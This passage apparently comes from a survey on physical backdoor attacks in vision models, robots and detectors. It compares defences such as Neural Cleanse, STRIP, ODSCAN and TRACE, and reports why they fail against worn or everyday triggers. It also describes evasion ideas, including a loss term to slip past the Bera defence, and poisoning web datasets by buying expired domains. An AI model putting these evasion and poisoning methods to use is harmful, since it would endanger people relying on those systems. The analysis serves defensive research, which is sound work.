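Stopping the harmful movement didn't always allow the robot to complete its original task. After Bera repaired the image, DexGraspVLA completed that task in 74% of trials with the trigger present. In many of the other trials, the robot presumably failed the task without making the harmful movement.

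A red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, was harder to remove than the checkerboard. This suggests that an upside-down cup or an open drawer could be harder still, although Li and colleagues didn't test either. Repainting an open drawer as closed might also cause the robot to make a new mistake. Bera examines only images, so it can't detect a trigger that comes through foot sensors.

The attacker in these tests didn't try to avoid Bera. Someone who controls fine-tuning could add a loss term that keeps the trigger's tokens close to normal ones, much as An and colleagues kept the arm's speed normal.

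## Tests of backdoor defences on physical triggers

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for digital triggers and tested them on edited images. Good published scores from these tests don't show whether the defences work against physical triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses. Bera, the defence that repairs a robot's camera images, is an exception because its designers tested it against triggers in front of a real robot.

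The choice of defence depends partly on how the attacker planted the backdoor. A company that bought its training photographs can inspect them and retrain the model, but someone who downloaded a finished model can only examine it or check each image as it arrives from the camera.

Wenger and colleagues ran the most detailed test of defences against physical triggers, using their classifiers of ten volunteers' faces. They considered seven defences and chose four: Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP. They left out one because it had no published code, another because it was available only for models trained on CIFAR-10, and Fine-Pruning because it requires images known to be clean, which they assumed the victim wouldn't have.

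### How the four defences work

Neural Cleanse examines a finished classifier. For each name the classifier can output, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that name to everyone. In the office door example, it should take large changes to make every employee look like person B. If there is a backdoor, a small pattern around the eyes may be enough to turn them all into person A. The search solves:

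$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(\theta,\; (1-m)\otimes x_i + m\otimes t,\; y\big) \; + \; \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean photograph, y is the name under test and t is the pattern. The mask m sets where the pattern appears and how strongly. The first term is low when the model gives every face the name y, the second keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between them. Neural Cleanse then compares the masks for all ten names. A mask far smaller than is typical gets a high anomaly score, and a score above 2 counts as a backdoor.

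Activation Clustering examines the activations of the training images, which are the numbers the network computes from each image before it chooses a label. Some images labelled "person A" really show person A, and others show colleagues in the sunglasses. The network relies on different features to label each kind, so their activations should form two separate groups. The defence splits these images into two groups and usually treats the smaller one as suspicious.

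Spectral Signatures relies on the same difference but looks for outliers. If $r_i$ is the list of activations for one image and $\bar r$ is the average for all images with that label, the defence finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. It then gives each image a score:

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains the classifier again.

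STRIP checks images while the classifier is in use. It blends each camera image with a series of clean pictures and runs the classifier on every blend. An ordinary face becomes hard to recognise under another face, so the answers are uncertain. If a trigger still shows through, the classifier should keep answering "person A". STRIP measures the uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

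Here $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to name k for one blend. STRIP averages H over all the blends and flags images whose average is unusually low. If the classifier gives one of ten names a probability of 100%, the entropy is 0 bits. If it gives person A 90% and splits the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.8 bits. If all ten names are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

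### Detection rates for objects worn on the face

Wenger and colleagues trained ten classifiers for each trigger, each with a different target person, at a poisoning rate of 25%. They ran the defences with the original developers' code and left out the earrings, which had made a poor trigger. The results were:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: classifiers flagged | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | STRIP: triggered inputs found |
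|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged 58 to 74% of clean images, a higher percentage than it caught among poisoned images. Flagging half of all images at random would have caught about as many poisoned images and discarded fewer clean ones.

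Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to flag 5% of clean photographs. At that setting, it missed 59% of photographs of people wearing the trigger sunglasses.

Spectral Signatures flagged over 40% of the poisoned images, but when Wenger and colleagues deleted everything it had flagged and retrained from scratch, attack success fell by less than 2%. Enough poisoned images probably remained to sustain the attack. The training set had 428 clean photographs and about 143 poisoned ones. If a filter removed 43% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, about 81 would remain, making up 16% of the training set. Wenger and colleagues had found that 15 to 25% was enough for an effective attack. To get the poisoned share down to 5%, a filter would have to remove about 84% of the poisoned images.

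### Why the defences failed

According to Wenger and colleagues, STRIP failed because physical triggers are hard to see after blending, so the classifier gives the blends a range of names, as it would for any other face. The rates in the table fit this explanation. STRIP did worst with the tattoo outline, which has thin lines, and best with sunglasses, tape and the bandana, which cover larger areas. The bright, distinctive patterns that researchers often use as digital triggers stay more visible after blending.

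Wenger and colleagues attribute the poor results of Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to overlapping activations. The correlation they calculated between activations for clean images and for images with a trigger ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses in the last layer they measured to 0.86 for dot stickers in an earlier one. Their explanation is that a network may already represent real objects in much the same way as other features of clean images, whereas an artificial pattern produces unusual activations.

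This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The sunglasses had the lowest correlation in both layers, so they should have been the easiest trigger to find. But Spectral Signatures found only 41% of the sunglasses images, its joint lowest rate for any trigger, and Activation Clustering found 47%. Wenger and colleagues give no correlations for a digital trigger, so it isn't clear how much lower those would be.

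It is also not entirely clear which classifiers were measured. The main text refers to the backdoored models in general, but the caption for the correlations describes a single model with a sunglasses backdoor. If all the values came from that model, the dots and tattoos weren't triggers in it, so there would be no reason to expect them to cause unusual activations.

The high poisoning rate may have mattered as much as the overlap. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photographs, and all 143 poisoned ones were labelled with the target's name, so they made up about 77% of the images under that label. A defence that treats the smaller group, or the outliers, as suspicious could easily delete the genuine photographs instead. This would help explain why Activation Clustering flagged clean images so often. Both defences might do better at a lower poisoning rate, but Wenger and colleagues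 tested them only at 25%.

They report that many anomaly scores were well below 2 but don't explain why Neural Cleanse failed. It probably missed the sunglasses and bandana because of their size. A mask that imitates a bandana has to cover much of the face, so it may not be much smaller than the masks for the other names. But Neural Cleanse also missed the tattoos, which were small, in all 20 classifiers. Their irregular lines may be harder for the search to reproduce.

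### Why Neural Cleanse caught the dots more often

Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten classifiers with a dot backdoor, three of the ten with white tape, and only one of the other 40. Of the triggers, dots and tape most resemble the coloured squares in digital experiments, since both are plain, flat and distinct from skin. A search that can produce a few patches of solid colour could imitate them fairly well.

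Wenger and colleagues don't offer a reason. With only ten classifiers per trigger, six detections are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the difference between dots and tape could be due to chance. The other three defences didn't detect dots notably better than other triggers, so any advantage probably comes from how Neural Cleanse searches rather than from dots being easy to detect in general. Repeating the test with skin-coloured dots and brightly coloured tattoos would help separate the effects of shape and contrast.

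### The same defences against jeans and wheels

A team at UChicago SAND Lab with some of the same members tested the four defences on classifiers whose triggers were objects in existing photographs, such as jeans, wheels and chain-link fences. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of the classifiers. Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images, and STRIP found 4%. If the team kept the earlier setting of 5% false alarms, STRIP did no better than flagging images at random.

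Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but deleting the flagged images and retraining lowered attack success by only 4% on average, probably because enough poisoned images remained to implant the backdoor. For example, a training set with ten classes, 250 clean images in each and a 20% poisoning rate would contain 625 poisoned images. Removing 65% of them would leave about 219, or 8% of the training set.

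A defence that looked for jeans might also find nothing if the classifier had really learned to respond to the people wearing them.

### Trying a list of accessories

UChicago SAND Lab knew of only one defence designed specifically for physical backdoors, the method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. The tester starts with a list of facial accessories. For each accessory and each name, the method calculates the classifier's loss, which is low when the accessory makes the classifier give that name. An accessory that makes the classifier give many different people the same name is a likely trigger.

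This avoids a weakness of Neural Cleanse, because large accessories are no harder to test than small ones. But the tester has to guess what kind of object the attacker chose. For some backdoors, a rough guess may be enough. Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor also responded to headbands and many hats, so a list with any of those could have revealed it. Their sunglasses backdoor responded to only one of 15 other pairs, so a tester could easily have missed it.

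### Detectors on the road

Object detectors are harder to defend than classifiers because a defence may have to identify phantom objects and missing bounding boxes as well as wrong classes.

Doan and colleagues tested existing defences on detectors with the MORPHING backdoor and concluded that they are "ill-equipped" to protect against physical triggers. Their abstract doesn't name the defences or give their detection rates, so readers can't tell from it which assumptions failed, as they can from the face study.

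Other attack papers make similar claims. *FIGhost* reports that several defences failed against its glowing ink. Huo and colleagues report that their attack, which uses interactions between objects, works both in physical environments and despite existing defences. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), which presents Luo and colleagues' cloaking attack, also reports physical tests and resistance to possible defences.

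People who propose a new attack benefit from showing that defences fail, and have little reason to spend weeks adjusting someone else's defence. People who design defences have the opposite incentive, and they mostly test on digital triggers. Still, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that many defences for classifiers work worse or fail when researchers apply them unchanged to object detectors. It recommends tests with physical triggers, partly hidden objects and varied lighting.

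### Reconstructing a trigger from a detector

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) adapts the approach behind Neural Cleanse to object detectors. The user needs a few clean images, usually about 20 per class, and full access to the model's weights. The program tries to reconstruct a trigger, and the user rejects the detector if the reconstruction is convincing.

A direct search would be far too slow. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes, and the program doesn't know which object the attacker targeted, what class it should become or where the trigger goes. Older scanners took about 50 hours per detector on average. *ODSCAN* narrows the search in several steps:

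1. It puts random patches on or near objects and records which other classes gain the highest scores. Poisoning leaves the victim and target classes only a small patch apart, so even a random patch may push the detector in the right direction. By default, it keeps the five most promising pairs of classes.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch to change many candidate boxes at once. It works on the detector's raw output, before the software removes duplicates and boxes with low confidence. A detector called SSD produces 8,732 such boxes for each image, and these already cover nearly every place where an object could appear.
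3. It picks out the boxes whose scores for the target class rise most, then concentrates on those.
4. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is. Both matter because an optimised patch can fool a clean detector more than half the time, as an adversarial patch does.

The program can look for all the backdoor effects this way if it treats "background" as another class. Cloaking changes a person's class to background, and a phantom object changes background to a person. If an attack moves a box, the original box becomes background and a nearby box replaces it.

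Cheng and colleagues tested *ODSCAN* on 334 clean detectors and 360 with backdoors. It classified 94% of them correctly on average, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. They report that it also worked on attacks where the trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, similar to the person under an umbrella.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the trigger is a small patch, and argue that other kinds are hard to use in the physical world. A sticky note, a laser spot or the bear on a T-shirt might count as a patch, but a sign turned on its post doesn't, and mud has no fixed shape. They describe triggers stamped onto images, so their results don't show how well the program would find a backdoor trained on photographs of a real T-shirt.

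A physical backdoor might be easier to find in one respect. Cheng and colleagues note that some attackers train a detector to respond only to the exact trigger, which makes the trigger hard to reconstruct. An attacker who uses a real object usually wants the backdoor to work despite changes in size, angle and light, so an approximate reconstruction might be enough to reveal it. However, Neural Cleanse's poor results on faces cast some doubt on this.

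### The TrojAI competition

Many of the detectors in that test came from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The organisers train many models, some with backdoors, and competing teams write programs that score how likely each one is to have a backdoor. Rounds 10 and 13 covered object detectors.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect program scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Cheng and colleagues report these results:

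| Round | *ODSCAN* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.951, second place | The winner was 1.2% ahead |
| 13 | 0.926, first place | Second place scored 0.763; the best analysis of weights scored 0.694 |

In weight analysis, a team trains a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their weights. For round 13, teams received 185 sample detectors, 89 of them backdoored. That is a small sample for learning to spot a backdoor among 35 to 44 million weights, especially as the round covered several data sets and architectures. Round 10 used one data set and two architectures, which Cheng and colleagues say suited this method better. A company that downloads a single detector will rarely have hundreds of similar ones to learn from, so round 13 is probably the better guide to how well the method would work in practice.

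*ODSCAN* took about seven minutes per object detector in round 13, which is fast enough for a company to scan every model before using it. But its AUC of 0.926 means that if it compared a random backdoored model with a random clean one, it would rank the clean one as more suspicious about one time in 14. The AUC also doesn't measure how many clean models a company would reject at a given cut-off.

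The traffic-sign images in the TrojAI competition are synthetic and include more than 4,000 kinds of sign, of which each detector learns between 2 and 128. Using synthetic images lets the organisers produce many models and know exactly which have backdoors, which would be very expensive with real signs and stickers. The competition is therefore good evidence of how scanners compare on digital triggers. It doesn't include the weak responses that a camera can cause, for example when a note on a distant sign covers only a few pixels.

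### Checking each image as it arrives

A user who can't inspect the weights needs a defence that works on images. Flipping and ShrinkPad are simple options, but an attacker who expects them can try to train a backdoor that survives them. Double resizing is another simple option for companies that train their own models.

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which is similar to STRIP but works on each bounding box separately. It blends the contents of a box with features from clean objects and measures the average entropy. Later researchers rebuilt it with 100 blends per box and flagged an image if the average fell outside 0.25 to 0.85. They found it inaccurate and objected that it needs a different rule for each type of attack, since a defender wouldn't know the type in advance. The original code wasn't public, so their version may have worked somewhat differently.

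*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a defence called TRACE. It uses the fact that a detector's confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on the background. About 90% of the balls in COCO, for example, appear on sports fields. A trigger pasted into many different scenes has no usual background, so the detector's confidence in it changes very little with the background.

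TRACE blends faint background pictures over the camera image and measures how much each object's confidence changes. If the confidence for a real person varies between 0.5 and 0.9, while that for a phantom "person" stays between 0.98 and 0.99, the unusually steady box is probably a trigger. TRACE also changes the foreground in different parts of the image to look for cloaking, because a trigger that hides objects makes the detections there less stable.

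The detector's confidence also stays steady for some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, because they all look alike. TRACE compares each object that has steady confidence scores with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that match closely. The defender needs only the detector's output and some pictures from the internet, not the detector's weights or training data.

The researchers tested TRACE on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR with seven kinds of attack. The *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”* lists three data sets, COCO, PASCAL VOC and the synthetic TrojAI signs, but no set of photographs or videos of real triggers. The tests included only attacks with a success rate above 90%, which many physical attacks don't reach on every detector.

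TRACE did much worse against attacks whose trigger is two natural objects appearing together. Those objects have their usual backgrounds, so the detector's response to them is less distinctive. This could be a serious weakness against the umbrella trigger. A distant sticky note might also escape detection if the faint background picture hides it, because the detector's confidence would then change with the background, as it does for an ordinary object.

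An attacker could also train the detector so that its confidence in triggers varies normally. The TRACE researchers tried this by adding a term to the training loss. TRACE still found the triggers when the term had a small weight, and the attack stopped working when the weight was large. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one way of adapting the attack, and they tested it against their own defence.

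### Which defences researchers have tried on real triggers

| Defence | What it examines | Triggers in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Finished classifier | Photographs of worn objects, and objects in existing photographs |
| Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | Training images | The same photographs |
| STRIP | Each incoming image | The same photographs |
| *ODSCAN* | Finished detector | Patches stamped on images, and ordinary objects appearing together |
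| Detector Cleanse | Each box in an incoming image | Digital triggers |
| TRACE | Each incoming image | Digital triggers, and ordinary objects appearing together |
| Bera | A robot's camera images | A real checkerboard and a bottle cap |

Researchers could test the newer detector defences on physical triggers without filming new scenes. Ma and colleagues have released the training images and videos for their bear T-shirt, so another team could train a detector on them and scan it with *ODSCAN*. The team could also run TRACE on the road and drone videos from Doan and colleagues, including those without a trigger. False alarms would matter a great deal in that test, because at 30 frames a second, a defence that wrongly flagged just 1% of frames would raise one about every three seconds.

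## What is known about systems in actual use

An attack on a working product has to succeed at several stages. Poisoned images must enter the training data, or a poisoned model must enter the product. The backdoor must survive data checks and later retraining. The attacker has to put the trigger in front of the right camera, and the rest of the system has to act on the model's mistake. Nearly all the experiments described so far start with the poison already in place, and most measure only the model's output. Evidence about real systems therefore comes mainly from research on other subjects, such as web data sets, company practices and adversarial patches.

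### Buying a place in the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated how an outsider could get images into large public data sets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The maintainers of many such sets publish only a list of web addresses with a name or caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

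For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% (about 40,000) of the captioned pictures in LAION-400M. Older face collections are more exposed. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.17% of VGG Face (about 4,400 pictures) and at least 0.32% of PubFig (about 190), which Wenger and colleagues used in their larger face test.

The attacker can't edit the published names, but he may not need to. If he replaces a celebrity's photograph with one of somebody else wearing the trigger sunglasses, the celebrity's name becomes a wrong label. In an object detector's training data, he could add a person in the trigger shirt to the original picture, and that person would have no bounding box. Carlini and colleagues didn't test either attack.

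To check whether people still download the old image lists, researchers bought some of the expired domains, logged the requests and returned only error messages. PubFig had at least 15 downloads a month and VGG Face at least three.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would reveal a swapped picture. PubFig had hashes, but almost no third-party download program checked them. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten data sets and recommended integrity checks, which six adopted. These checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized copy, and can't detect that a picture was poisoned before the maintainer collected it.

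### The share of poisoned images or the number

A poisoning rate of 3%, roughly that of the bear T-shirt attack, means a few hundred images in a small research data set, 30,000 in a set of a million, and about 12 million in LAION-400M. For LAION-400M, the 40,000 pictures available for $60 would be far too few if success depends on the share of images poisoned, but they could be more than an attacker needs if a fixed number is enough.

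The vision experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images or their number. Most of them vary the poisoning rate within one data set, so both rise together. In the umbrella study, for example, success levelled off above a poisoning rate of 0.9%, but the threshold could equally be about a thousand images.

The closest evidence comes from Wenger and colleagues' face dataset. When they added photographs of 65 public figures to those of their ten volunteers, the number of poisoned photographs probably stayed about the same while their share of the data fell. On the VGG16 network, sunglasses still worked every time, but white tape's success rate fell from 98% to 68%. A strong trigger may therefore need only a certain number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, while a weak one may work less well as clean images are added. This evidence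 is only suggestive, because adding people also changed the task and the target names.

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the set. The attack changed the model's label for one chosen picture 60% of the time. This shows that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can alter a very large model. But the attack only had to work on one known picture, while a physical trigger has to work on pictures nobody has taken yet, which probably requires more poisoned images.

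A controlled test would keep the poisoned images the same and add clean ones in steps, from ten thousand to several million.

### What companies take from outside

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI. 71.6% reported that outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% reported that the data was public. Only 4.7% reported that third parties could both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor attack requires.

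The 4.7% figure probably understates the exposure to physical triggers, because someone who runs a street camera might well answer that outsiders can't submit inputs, even though anyone can walk past it. Data that a company keeps private can also come from public sources. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources.

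Third-party models are a more common route by which a backdoor could enter a system. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tune such models, and only about a quarter use none.

The survey also suggests that researchers often study conditions that are uncommon in practice. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey results, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data. Few companies took that share of their data from public sources, and most took either very little or a great deal.

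The survey answers are self-reported and come from people in many industries, about 9% of them in the car industry. Roughly a quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions blank. The survey is a reasonable guide to how often companies use outside models, but a rough one to how many vision products an attacker could reach.

### Checks and retraining

Data cleaning may still remove poisoned images that enter a dataset. Grosse and colleagues point out that nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to public data. A sharp photograph of a man in sunglasses, filed under someone else's name, will pass a check that removes only blurred pictures and duplicates, but it should stand out if the company compares each face with others under the same name.

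*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. Poisoning more images can therefore make a trigger more reliable but also increase the risk of detection. The *TransCAB* shirt attack used 20 images, which suggests that this trade-off isn't always severe.

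Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning cut the bear T-shirt's success rate from 99% to 79%, but did not reduce it at close range. Training a new model from scratch on the same data can plant the backdoor again, because the poisoned images are still there. Switching to a different pretrained model would remove a backdoor that came with the old one, but companies usually switch to improve accuracy, so an attacker can't easily predict when it will happen.

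### Common triggers go off by accident

Once a backdoor is in a product, a common trigger will activate it by chance, and somebody may notice. The attacker can choose a rare trigger that seldom appears by accident, but it will look odd to guards, witnesses, and anyone who sees it repeatedly in the training images.

Suppose the office door handles 1,000 entries a day. If one person in 200 wears a hat that sets off the bandana backdoor half the time, the system will mistake someone for person A two or three times a day. Person A's records would soon show her entering the office while she was on holiday. If only one person in a million wears the trigger, such a mistake should happen about once every three years.

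People who trigger a backdoor by accident don't always expose the attacker. All vision systems make mistakes, so a company may blame a few misidentifications on poor lighting. Cloaking is even harder to notice, because a detector doesn't record the people it misses. The backdoor could harm strangers for a long time before anyone connected the failures with the trigger object.

Accidental activation is a strong argument against using smiles, umbrellas or mud as triggers, but a weaker one against physical backdoors in general, because an attacker can make accidents rarer. The trigger can be an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects, such as Han and colleagues' traffic cones, and the training data can include correctly labelled images of things that resemble the trigger.

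### Missed frames and lost objects

Suppose the tracking software in a car or security system drops an object after five missed frames, and a cloaking trigger works on 78% of frames. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of missing any particular run of five would be:

$$0.78^5 \approx 0.29$$

If misses are independent from frame to frame, a per-frame miss rate of 78% means that the chance of missing five given frames in a row is about 29%. Over one second of video at 30 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of five misses rises to about 97%. A tracker that drops an object after five consecutive misses would therefore offer little protection.

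Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe a tracker that keeps undetected objects for longer. With settings taken from earlier work, at 30 frames a second, it drops an object only after 60 missed frames and starts tracking a new one after six detections in a row. If an attack succeeds in 78% of frames, the chance of missing the object in a particular run of 60 is less than one in a million. Even at 98%, the chance is only about 30%. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only erases detection boxes needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker.

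That conclusion applies to an object the system is already tracking. If the trigger works from the moment a person comes into view, the detector finds her in only 22% of frames. The chance of six detections in a row is then about one in 9,000, so the tracker might never start following her. A bear on a shirt is hard to make out at long range, so a car would probably detect the wearer before the trigger took effect and keep tracking her. Someone who steps out from behind a van close to the car would be more likely to go untracked.

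Real frames aren't independent, because the causes of success and failure last for many frames. A shirt stays creased, a sign stays in shadow, and a trigger too small to recognise in one frame is still too small a thirtieth of a second later. Misses therefore tend to come in long runs. In the extreme case, where all five frames succeed or fail together, the chance of missing all five is 78% instead of 29%. The order of hits and misses in each video would show where a real system falls between these values.

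Jia and colleagues also misled the tracker by using an adversarial patch to remove a car's box and draw another slightly to one side, so that the tracker followed the false box in the wrong direction. With three consecutive frames altered, this worked nearly every time on 20 recorded driving clips, while attacks that only erased boxes worked at most 25% of the time. A backdoor that shifts boxes might mislead the tracker in the same way, with far fewer successful frames than cloaking needs.

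Some researchers have tested the whole chain from detection through tracking and planning to control. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measured outcomes such as collisions for three attacks that hide objects from detectors. It found that limitations in their designs kept the attacks from having much effect on the complete system, and it proposed a new attack that takes the system into account. Backdoor researchers could use the same kind of test.

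### Stop signs in four commercial cars

The best evidence about products on sale comes from tests of adversarial patches. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands, without naming them individually. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs. The researchers made stickers using three published methods for hiding signs, each optimised on two openly available detectors. They drove each car past every relevant sign three times.

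Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from one car on every attempt. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers moved their attacks from one model to another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car system on real roads. Both results can be true because one of the four cars was also vulnerable, and a test on a single car can't show how common the weakness is.

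Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, where those three still behaved as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while a false sign has to appear only once.

They split the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch j, the estimated success rates against the whole system are:

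$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{false sign} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 78% success rate in each, hiding works 29% of the time, as in the tracker example, and a false sign works more than 99.9% of the time. Like that example, the formulas have the weakness of treating the stretches as independent.

The next table applies the hiding formula to outdoor tests in which the attacker knew the detector. The estimates average over driving speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of memorising times:

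| Hiding method | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 57% | 7% |
| SIB | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 48% | 5% |

RP₂ worked on every frame at 25 to 30 m but on only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m, so the car would almost certainly detect the sign before reaching it. SIB's false sign worked on only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but the false sign's estimated success rate against the system was still 88%.

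Sign memory can't explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The more likely cause is that stickers optimised on one model often fail on another. A backdoor would avoid this problem because it would be inside the car's own model, so the 6.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often a backdoor would work. Memory is still relevant to both kinds of attack because it comes after the detector.

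How memory affects a sticky-note attack is less clear, because the detector still reports a sign, though the wrong one. Wang and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The attack fails if the car keeps a correct reading from before the note was clearly visible, but if it uses the latest reading, the note may take effect just as the car arrives. They didn't test which rule the cars follow.

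The conditions also made hiding the sign harder than it would be in normal traffic. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, where covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. They judged success by the sign shown on the driver's display, so the test doesn't show whether any car would have braked.

### Recorded incidents and official advice

Neither the NIST guide nor the studies described here document a physical backdoor in a deployed vision product. This doesn't prove that none exists, because these sources don't cover every incident, an error caused by a backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake, and a company that found a backdoor might not disclose it.

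Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot offensive behaviour within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that family of malware. None of these cases involved a camera, and in all three the system kept learning from material that outsiders sent it after release. A face recogniser that retrains on new customers' photographs would have a similar weakness, but a door camera with a fixed model would not.

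Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison data. In one collection of about three million pictures, they found a single domain that had changed owners and now served different images, which were advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, although they could examine only a sample of the domains with altered pictures.

The NIST guide treats backdoors as an established class of attack and cites the face experiments with sunglasses and earrings. It describes poisoning as "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also accepts, citing Carlini and colleagues, that someone with little money could control part of a public data set. Both claims are reasonable, since getting a few pictures into a public collection is much easier than making a specific company's product respond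 to a chosen object, such as a hat.

The protections the guide covers are access controls, records of where data came from, integrity checks, data cleaning and inspection of finished models. It warns that most backdoor defences assume a fixed trigger pattern and a standard image classifier, so everyday objects used as triggers could defeat them. It calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that buys a detector has to decide how much checking is enough.

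### Why an attacker might choose a wig instead

Criminals already fool face recognition without backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

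Attackers also prefer simple methods when they know a machine-learning model is checking them. The guide describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 deliberately altered web pages among 4,600 that had confused the model. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. Similarly, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, which also works on human drivers and requires no access to training data.

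A backdoor makes more sense for someone who expects to use it many times or can't risk a visible attempt. A supplier could plant one in a model and wait until hundreds of customers had installed it. An employee who labels the company's images already has most of the access needed to plant one. Wearing ordinary glasses past a guard is also safer than wearing a mask.

For most products, simple attacks are more likely than backdoors, especially where a fraudster can try again after each failure. The backdoor threat is most serious for widely reused models and for sites where one successful entry would be very damaging. Buyers in these cases have good reason to ask where a model and its data came from, even without a recorded attack.
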